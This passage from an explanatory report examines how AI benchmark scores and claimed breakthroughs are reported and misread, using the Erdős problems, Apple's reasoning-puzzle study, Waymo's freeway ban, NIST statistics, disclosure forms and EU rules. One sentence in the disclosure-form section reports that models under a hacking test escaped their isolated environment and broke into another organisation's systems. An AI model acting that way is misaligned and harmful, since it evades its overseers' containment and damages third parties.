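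GPT-4 passed the exam by any of these figures. But even if the 90th percentile had been correct, it would not have meant that GPT-4 was a better lawyer than nine out of ten people. As Martínez points out, the exam covers general principles rather than any state's law, and practicing law doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. In the first section's terms, the exam tested GPT-4 on new items of a familiar type.

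### Ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder observed that this made it sound as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. His website listed the problems as "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

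Some reactions then understated what GPT-5 had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who ran the searches, describe harder work in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). The solution to Problem 1043 was in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. For Problem 750, GPT-5 found a theorem about a slightly different question, which gave a large set of points in two groups, with no links inside either group. Erdős had asked for a single large group without links, and GPT-5 pointed out that the larger of the two met this requirement.

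Finding a forgotten solution saves mathematicians from solving the same problem twice. As a graduate student, Sawhney had spent time on Problem 490 before discovering that someone had solved it decades earlier. A search that finds nothing also helps, because it makes it more likely that the problem is unsolved. People had already produced the ten solutions GPT-5 found, so finding them was good evidence that it could search, read and connect technical papers, but no evidence that it could solve a problem nobody had solved.

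Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, soon made a similar mistake, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 that the pair had obtained from an AI model, believing it to be the first that an AI had found without help. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. On 4 January 2026, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. This was evidence, within three months of the October correction, that AI could do more than look up answers.

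### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people took as proof that AI models cannot reason. The paper tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk makes the puzzle longer while the rules stay the same.

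The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Close to that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues described a "complete accuracy collapse" and concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity. Some readers left out the qualification about complexity. For example, *Complete Accuracy Collapse* (2025), a post in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, said the paper proved that such models "aren't doing much reasoning at all".

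*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied within days. Lawsen pointed out that Apple had counted models as failing a puzzle that was sometimes impossible. In it, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions, and there is no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people. Lawsen also objected that the largest Hanoi puzzles required more output than the models could produce, since fifteen disks take 32,767 moves. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, the models nearly always got it right, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

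Apple's researchers removed the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but defended their main findings. They noted that with eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before the models reached their output limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results partly supported each side. The model got 100 pairs across the river when the boat held four people, but it still failed at Hanoi with about eight disks, even when it had to produce only a few moves at a time.

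A small error rate can produce a collapse like this. If a model gets each move right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, it completes t moves with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per move, it would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that the models fail at carrying out a plan, not at reasoning. When they tested models on looking up numbers and adding them to a running total, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 steps and GPT-5 over 2,100.

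Later work supports this explanation but complicates it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split a 20-disk Hanoi puzzle into separate steps and made more than a million moves without a mistake. But Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this approach can fail on another of Apple's puzzles, in which red and blue checkers have to swap places. When GPT-5.2 chose each move separately by majority vote, it solved none of the puzzles with 15 checkers of each colour, but 96% of those with 16. Voting didn't help because the model kept making the same mistakes at a few difficult positions. Once it could look eight moves ahead, it solved all the puzzles of both sizes.

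Apple had therefore found a real weakness, which matters to anyone who wants a model to work through a long procedure unaided. But it is weak evidence about whether models can reason, just as a clerk who gets the total of a thousand receipts wrong may still know how to add. The larger puzzles were longer versions of the same problems, so the results are also weak evidence about how models handle unfamiliar ones.

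### Proofs that were new to everyone

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with a spacing of 1 has nearly 2n such pairs, because most points have four neighbours and each pair contains two points. With a spacing of 1/5, most points have twelve others at distance 1, because 3² + 4² = 5², and the number of pairs approaches 6n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the best grids. More exactly, for any ε above 0, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

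Most mathematicians believed the limit held, but the model found arrangements that break it. It used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem before, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI, apparently having learned from the October episode, published the proof together with comments from nine leading mathematicians. One of them, Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation". Within weeks, other mathematicians had improved the result, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

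On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, also from an internal model. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. One example is a rotation of ordinary space, which maps its axis to itself. An operator is bounded if it stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor, and a Hilbert space is a space with lengths and angles, here with complex numbers as coordinates. The question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the single point zero. For example, the operator that turns (a, b, c, …) into (0, a, b, c, …) keeps no line in place, but it maps the sequences that begin with zero into themselves.

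Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace. Mathematicians had built operators like this on other infinite-dimensional spaces, but not on a Hilbert space. One of them, Per Enflo, had argued for the opposite answer in a 2023 preprint, so the model could not simply have looked up the answer.

Anthropic also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt this version and ran it through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. Without that step, the programs could have certified a valid proof of something mathematicians already knew, which would have been a version of the Erdős mistake.

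People have to rely on such checks even more for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude's help. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages, so nobody is likely to read all of it. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) also called it a claim, although Alpöge had released the Lean code with the announcement.

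In other cases, people and AI divided the work. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Since the 1990s, computer scientists had known a method that uses random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network, but they didn't know whether a method without random choices could be as fast. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published such a method in November 2026. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, they credited the main ideas to the model 6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

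A new result can come from an existing method. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions are needed to generate the rest. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches found previously unknown curves that raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a Quanta Magazine article of November 2026.

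### Recombination and ordinary reliability

The 2026 proofs refute the prediction that AI could not settle a question that had defeated the experts. People often based this prediction on the claim that models only recombine what people already knew. The elliptic curve records would have been compatible with the prediction, since people already had the method. The proofs don't rule out the recombination claim itself. The unit distance proof, for example, used existing tools from number theory. But any proof can be described as a sequence of known steps, so this doesn't distinguish AI from human mathematicians.

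These proofs show much less about whether a model will be right on an ordinary task. Mathematicians can check a proof, so they can let a model try many times and throw away the failures. A model that proves a certain theorem in 3% of its attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and the public will hear only about the correct proof. If the same model were right only 3% of the time about rental contracts, a tenant who asked it one question and couldn't check the answer would have a 97% chance of being misled. Real success rates on such questions are far higher, but nobody can work them out from a list of theorems.

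### Waymo at a closed freeway

Waymo's driverless cars are the opposite case, in which a good average came first and a striking failure followed. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) notes that the cars could still use ordinary streets.

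In the same month, Fortune reported on Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis found that the cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Both findings can be true, because an average depends on how often each situation comes up. Suppose closed or partly closed roads make up one in every 10,000 miles driven, and a driverless car is 100 times as likely to injure someone there as a human driver is on an average mile. If the human average is 1, these roads add 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 to the driverless average. If the driverless rate is 0.17 everywhere else, the total is 0.18, which is 82% below the human average. If the cars never hurt anyone at a closure, the figure would be 83%, a difference that an analyst who saw only the total would hardly notice.

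This problem could not have shown up in the total anyway. The analysis stops in June, and Waymo says the incident with the police cars caused no collisions or injuries, so it would not count as an injury crash.

A self-driving fleet's average safety record is useful to a passenger, but a road worker needs to know how the cars behave at road closures, and even millions of miles can include too few closures to tell. If a fleet passed 300 closures without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence. The cars also run much the same software, so a weakness in one, unlike one human driver's carelessness, is probably shared by all of them. Regulators therefore have good reason to act on a handful of incidents.

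The video is almost no evidence of how safe the cars are on city streets. Most drivers know not to overtake a police roadblock, so viewers who judge the car as they would a person could easily conclude that a car that tries it must be bad at driving in general. California's regulators avoided that mistake by banning the cars only where they had failed. The ban stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026).

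### Which cases people hear about

The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that failed attempts by AI to solve open problems rarely get published, while successes go viral, The Decoder reports. This can make the success rate look much higher than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed. If people report 90% of the successes and 1% of the failures, the public hears of 18 successes and about 10 failures. The success rate then appears to be nearly two-thirds instead of 2%.

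Researchers who count every attempt find rates of that size. At the time of Tao's warning in early 2026, a database of attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of 1% to 2%, mostly on easier problems. In May, a team at Google DeepMind reported that its best system had solved 9 of 353 open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. Bloom had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%.

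These rates are low, but the questions were extremely hard. Nobody had previously solved any of the 68 problems, so a 3% success rate is no reason to think that GPT-6 Astra is bad at ordinary mathematics. Public reports of failures are also selective, because people rarely share videos of a driverless car stopping correctly at a roadblock.

A single confirmed case can still refute a claim that something never or always happens. One new proof by an AI refutes the claim that AI can never produce new mathematics, and one driverless car entering a closed construction zone refutes the claim that these cars always recognise a closed road. Looking at individual cases can also reveal a cause that an average hides. Apple's scores for the river puzzle looked like evidence about reasoning until someone examined the individual puzzles and noticed that some had no solution.

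## How evaluation results are reported and read

A benchmark score is an average over the questions that the benchmark's makers chose, so readers have to decide which other questions it applies to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the share of the benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly. Generalised accuracy is the share it would answer correctly among all questions similar to those in the benchmark.

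The same score can be used to estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, but it estimates benchmark accuracy more precisely. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. This makes both estimates uncertain. The estimate of generalised accuracy is also uncertain because the benchmark's makers could have chosen other questions, which might have been easier or harder for the model.

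### One score with two margins of error

Suppose a model takes a test of 198 questions, the number in the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. It always gets 138 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its expected score is (138 + 0.5 × 40)/198, or about 80%.

Let n be the number of questions, k the number of trials per question, and pᵢ the chance that the model answers question i correctly. The inconsistency within questions, W, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.051 here. The variation between questions, B, is the variance of the pᵢ, which is 0.111. The 95% margins are then

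benchmark accuracy: 1.96 × √(W/nk)

generalised accuracy: 1.96 × √(B/n + W/nk).

| Trials per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 1.0 points | 4.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.6 points |

Repeating the test can remove all the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, but it barely helps with generalised accuracy, because only adding questions can bring that margin of error below 4.6 points. The usual textbook formula for a percentage gives a margin of 5.6 points, which is right for generalised accuracy after one trial but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, which is more conservative, gives 9.7 points.

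NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, points out that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. For example, a second model might always answer 128 of the 198 questions correctly, never answer 30 correctly, and get 40 right half the time, which puts it 5 points below the first model. After ten trials per question, the margin of error on this gap is 1.4 points for benchmark accuracy, so the first model is clearly better at these 198 questions. For generalised accuracy, the margin is about 7 points if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, so the gap could be due to which questions the benchmark's makers happened to choose.

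The models' mistakes may be related, though. If the second model behaves exactly like the first except that it also fails ten questions the first always gets right, the margin on the gap in generalised accuracy is only about 3.4 points, and the difference is clear again. Readers need the results for each question to tell whether the mistakes are related, because the two scores and their separate margins don't show this.

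### What a statistical model adds

Keller and colleagues also analysed scores with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique that is well established in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, the chance p that an AI model answers a question correctly satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − d,

where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance on an average question, for which d is 0, and a 35% chance on a hard one for which d is 2. The analyst assumes that difficulties follow some distribution, typically a bell curve, and then estimates them from the answers.

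The researchers applied a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) to results from 22 leading AI models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. In NIST's GPQA-Diamond comparison, the GLMM gave much the same accuracies as simple averages, with narrower margins of error for generalised accuracy. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, including one about how the difficulty of questions varies. If the actual pattern is quite different, the narrower margins may be wrong. The method provides some ways to check this.

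An overall score hides differences between subjects and in how consistently models answer. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, so a chemist who relied on the overall GPQA-Diamond score would probably expect too much. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. A model tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but its answers about a given argument more often varied between right and wrong across attempts. Asking several times and taking the most common answer is therefore more likely to help with the arguments, while someone who uses a model to read tables would do better to find out which ones it misreads.

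### Tasks that neither margin covers

Two models could have identical results on the 198 questions but differ widely when a laboratory asks them to plan experiments, with one producing a usable plan 75% of the time and the other 10%. The formulas use only the results on the 198 questions, so both models would get a score of 80% with the same two margins. A test with a million questions of the same kind would reduce the margin for generalised accuracy to less than a tenth of a point, but it still wouldn't show which model plans better.

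Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* explains that people who hear that a model answered 430 of 500 questions correctly tend to conclude that it has an ability such as strong reasoning. That conclusion extends beyond those 500 questions to questions in other wordings and formats, and to the model's eventual use.

The phrase "similar questions" is vague, even when the margin is stated as precisely as 4.7 points. Benchmark makers rarely draw questions at random from a list of all similar ones, because no such list exists. Two experts could accept the calculation and still disagree about whether it applies to a question from a neighbouring field.

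### Missing details

To interpret a score, readers also need to know how the testers obtained it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside organisation had reported results. The outside organisations gave 17% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

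For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold does not account for chance. With the mix of questions in the worked example, two runs of a test would differ by more than five points about 3% of the time if it had 198 questions and about 39% of the time if it had 30. Some of the 94 disagreements are therefore probably noise. Some of the missing settings may be in the original reports but not in the databases that the researchers used.

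Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents using a method they registered in advance. The documents included system cards (developers' reports on their own models), papers introducing benchmarks and reports by independent evaluators. In each one, two coders from outside the team took the first score for a capability and recorded how fully the text described the test behind it. The percentages below are for the 38 documents that qualified, except the figure for acquired contamination, which is for the 21 of those where it was possible.

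| Information about the test | Reported in full | At least mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Results for subgroups of questions | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% |
| Whether others can generate fresh questions | 11% | 50% |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% |

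None of the documents addressed all five types of contamination.

The elicitation budget is the effort that testers spend drawing out a model's best performance, and it can greatly affect scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, for instance, tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. To count as reporting the budget in full, a document had to identify the testing software and give at least two further details, such as the number of attempts and how the testers chose among them. Nearly all the documents mentioned the subject, but only five met this standard. Because the sample is small, the true share of similar documents that meet it could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%.

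System cards reported elicitation budgets less often than benchmark papers did, by 21 percentage points, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. One reason may be that a system card covers dozens of tests and has little room for each.

The coders often disagreed. They gave the same code in 65% of cases, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

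κ = (o − e)/(1 − e),

where o is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa for the eight items, in a version that treats near misses more leniently, ranged from 0 to 0.35.

The lowest kappa values make the coders' disagreement look greater than it was. If two coders independently mark 90% of documents "absent" and 10% "present", they will agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of zero. This explains the zeros for derivative and distributional contamination, which the documents rarely discussed. The coders did disagree about subgroup results, agreeing on only 45% of documents. They also disagreed about acquired contamination, often because they couldn't determine whether the model could access outside information during the test. In 10 of 35 documents, they identified different benchmarks as the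 first one reported.

A study author who had done none of the coding settled the disputed cases. The percentages therefore depend partly on that person's judgement, but many decisions would have to change for 13% to become a majority. The two coders had a manual and a list of search terms and still disagreed about what some reports disclose, so a journalist with only an hour is unlikely to judge this more reliably.

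### Forms, checklists and cards

Angulo and colleagues propose that developers publish a short form with every score. It has four fields:

- results for relevant subgroups of questions
- the elicitation budget
- what the testers did about each of the five types of contamination
- whether the procedure for generating new questions is public

For each type of contamination, the developer enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An "unknown" should come with a reason, so that readers can distinguish something nobody could check from something the developer didn't check or won't reveal.

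In one worked example, the form accompanies a score on a genetics test. Direct contamination is marked as controlled because the answers are unpublished, and derivative contamination as not controlled because the questions come from public case reports. Temporal contamination is marked as unknown because outsiders can't verify the model's training cutoff. Acquired contamination is marked "controlled" because the testers disconnected the network and read the records of the test. A program that checks the forms flags this last entry because nobody monitored whether the model stayed within its isolated environment, in which case the form's rules require "unknown". This monitoring matters because in July 2026 models undergoing a hacking test escaped from such an environment and broke into another organisation's systems.

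The form relies on people to fill it in honestly, because outsiders can't verify most of the entries. The researchers say it can make a missing claim easy to notice but can't prevent false ones.

Another standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), is a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It covers what the tests measure, how the testers ran them and how the results affected decisions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist is mainly for specialists who want to review a developer's work.

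Evaluation Cards, a system Reuel and colleagues built, is also designed for people without technical training. It collects existing records on a website, so nobody has to fill in another form, and traces each score to its source. For example, it traces a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests, to one version, MATH-500. Researchers can see which settings are missing from the records. Other readers get a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", and a note on what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

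The cards' design draws on interviews with 12 people, including policy staff, who all said that policymakers have little time and need clear takeaways. Interviewees mostly liked the cards, and one said they saved a huge amount of time. The interviews didn't test whether readers draw more accurate conclusions from the cards.

### Official guidance and reliability

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, draft guidance on benchmark tests that a computer runs and marks. It covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is primarily for technical staff, but the agency also invited comments from people who use the results, such as managers and procurement specialists.

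*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. It tells evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure, partly to limit the claims they can make afterwards. It also recommends comparing results with those of people or other systems where useful, since otherwise a reader can't tell whether 10% is a good score. But it leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), goes a little further by asking evaluators to state which contexts of use a test should inform, so a buyer could at least compare those contexts with their own intended use.

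Researchers at Princeton think the NIST draft focuses too much on accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks the agency to add four aspects of reliability:

- consistency, whether a system gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, whether it copes with changes such as a reworded request
- predictability, whether its stated confidence shows when it will fail
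- safety, how much harm its failures cause

Suppose two AI agents each succeed in 70% of attempts at 100 tasks. One always succeeds at the same 70 tasks, so users can avoid giving it the 30 it fails. The other has a 70% chance of success at every task, so users can't avoid its failures by choosing tasks, and it would succeed five times in a row at only about 17 of the 100. Testers could detect this difference by measuring the variation within and between questions, as NIST's AI 800-3 does, provided they ran every task several times.

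AI 800-3 doesn't measure the other three aspects, which are more relevant to new situations. A model may get the same result every time it sees one wording of a request but fail when a customer phrases it differently. In a Princeton study of 14 models, Rabanser and colleagues tested consistency as well as performance under reworded requests and simulated technical faults. They found only a marginal improvement in overall reliability, and they call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a limited set of benchmarks.

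They also want reports to state whether a person will check the system's work. An accuracy of 90% may be fine for an assistant whose drafts someone reads, but too low for a system that issues refunds unsupervised. The case for including reliability is strong, but running every task five times takes about five times as much computing. A report with twelve measures of reliability, the number in the Princeton study, would also be even harder for a non-specialist to read.

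### What readers make of a score

There seems to be little research on how the public, journalists or officials understand AI scores, or on how the press reports them. Angulo and colleagues note that nobody has tested how well readers understand disclosure tools such as theirs.

The closest study of journalists examines how they use AI, not how well they explain other people's tests to their readers. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that journalists tended to make "vibe-based" judgements of a model's immediate output and adjust their requests until they were satisfied. Some wanted a standard benchmark for the whole industry, while others preferred guidance on testing AI for their own purposes.

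There is better evidence that people misread METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. One of the researchers who developed the measure has listed ways people misinterpret it (METR, 2026). METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. People take such figures to mean that the model can work alone for that long, but models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. The model will also fail at many shorter tasks, so the figure does not mean that a manager can hand over all of them.

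The estimate was also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and it covered mostly software and research tasks. A follow-up study found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Thompson, a journalist who examined METR's chart of these results, quotes a METR staff member as saying that people read too much into the chart in "a bunch of ways". Such remarks are experts' impressions of common mistakes, so they don't show how many readers make them.

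Comparisons with people can also mislead. *Human learning about AI performance* proposes that people judge an AI with the same assumptions they use for other people. If so, calling a model "PhD-level" because of its score on a science exam will suggest that it can do other things that someone with a PhD can do, such as running an experiment, even though the exam may test none of them.

A percentage can confuse people if they don't know what it is a percentage of. In 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues reported how people in five cities understood a 30% chance of rain. Many thought it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area, when it means that it rains on 30% of days with such a forecast. A score of "80% on a science test" might confuse people in the same way.

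Clearer formats can help readers. In trials that Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published in 2009, a simple table of a drug's benefits and side effects helped people choose the better of two drugs. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) similarly proposes a standard label for AI, like those on food, with links to the underlying evidence. Stating uncertainty also seems to do little harm. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that giving a numerical range around a statistic reduced people's trust in it only slightly.

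These findings may not carry over to AI. A drug trial measures outcomes that patients care about, such as whether their heartburn goes away, while few people care about a model's exam results for their own sake. Readers of AI scores also have to infer from the test how well the model would do a job, and they would still have to do this if the table of scores were better designed.

### A headline rewritten

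Suppose the model in the worked example produces the headline "AI scores 80% on PhD-level science test". The questions are multiple-choice and have been online since 2023, and the testers gave the model ten attempts at each. A newspaper could tell its readers this instead:

> The model answered about 80% of 198 multiple-choice science questions correctly. The questions have been online since 2023, and the developer has not said whether the model trained on them. If the model did not, it would probably get between 75% and 85% of similar new questions right. The test included no laboratory work, research planning or unsolved problems, so the score does not measure how well the model would do at these.

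The range uses the margin for generalised accuracy because most readers will care about questions other than these 198. The condition before it is needed because the calculation would be wrong if the model had memorised some of the answers. The statement leaves out "PhD-level" because the term describes the people who might find the questions manageable, not what the model can do. An editor with room for only one line could use "AI scores 80% on public science test", which is no longer than the original.

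Nobody has tested whether this wording works better, but a test would be easy to run. Researchers could show the headline to one group and the statement to another, then ask both to predict how the model would do on new exam questions and on planning an experiment. The better wording would be the one whose readers made predictions closer to the model's actual results.

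## How laws, safety rules and risk assessments treat untested situations

Regulators and AI companies use test results to decide whether a model can go on the market, so they have to judge how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. Their rules refer to generality, robustness, intended patients or dangerous capabilities, and rarely to "new" situations. These four terms cover different kinds of newness.

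### Generality and robustness in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Generality here means the range of tasks a model can perform, so a model trained on a thousand different tasks would qualify even if it failed at every other task. A system that could learn any puzzle game from scratch might not qualify if it could do nothing else.

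In practice, officials estimate the range of tasks a model can handle from the amount of computation used to train it. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties.

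Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws largely assume that models become more capable through more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer. California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. In December 2026, an Anthropic co-founder disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer operations than this to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. A threshold based on computing power can therefore miss some of the most capable models.

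The AI Act's duties on accuracy and robustness apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must perform consistently throughout their lifetime and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. Their developers must also take account of the place and setting where people will use them. These duties deal with what the first section calls new conditions for a familiar task.

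Risk assessments under the EU AI Act cover a system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act doesn't require a developer to show that the system can cope with situations nobody foresaw. For those, it relies on human oversight, monitoring after the sale and reports of serious incidents. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

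Developers of models with systemic risk have had to evaluate them since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce this began a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign it commit to tests whose results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test environment. They also commit to drawing out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and to some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The open-ended testing comes closer than the duty of robustness to what the public means by something new, because testers are supposed to look for abilities that nobody has listed in advance.

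### The intended patients and hospitals

Medical device regulators focus more narrowly on whether a product works for the patients and hospitals it is meant for. In 2021, the American, Canadian and British regulators published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, and an international forum of regulators issued its own version in 2025. Under these non-binding principles, developers should use data that represent the intended patients, test the device under clinically relevant conditions, and monitor it once it is in use. They should also make sure that the test data are independent of the training data, checking for overlap in patients and hospitals as well as in images.

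Suppose a tool finds 95% of tumours on scans from one make of scanner and 70% on scans from another. If 90% of the scans in a trial come from the first make, the tool finds 92.5% overall. A hospital that owns only the second make would miss 30% of tumours. The hospital could see this before buying the tool if the trial reported results separately for each site and type of equipment.

Regulators can also limit a product's use to the conditions its developer has tested, much as California barred Waymo's cars from freeways but not from city streets. This works less well for general-purpose models, because people use them in ways their developers never considered. The second International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably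 predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. NIST's two kinds of accuracy do not close this gap, because both concern questions like those in the test.

### From a test score to a decision

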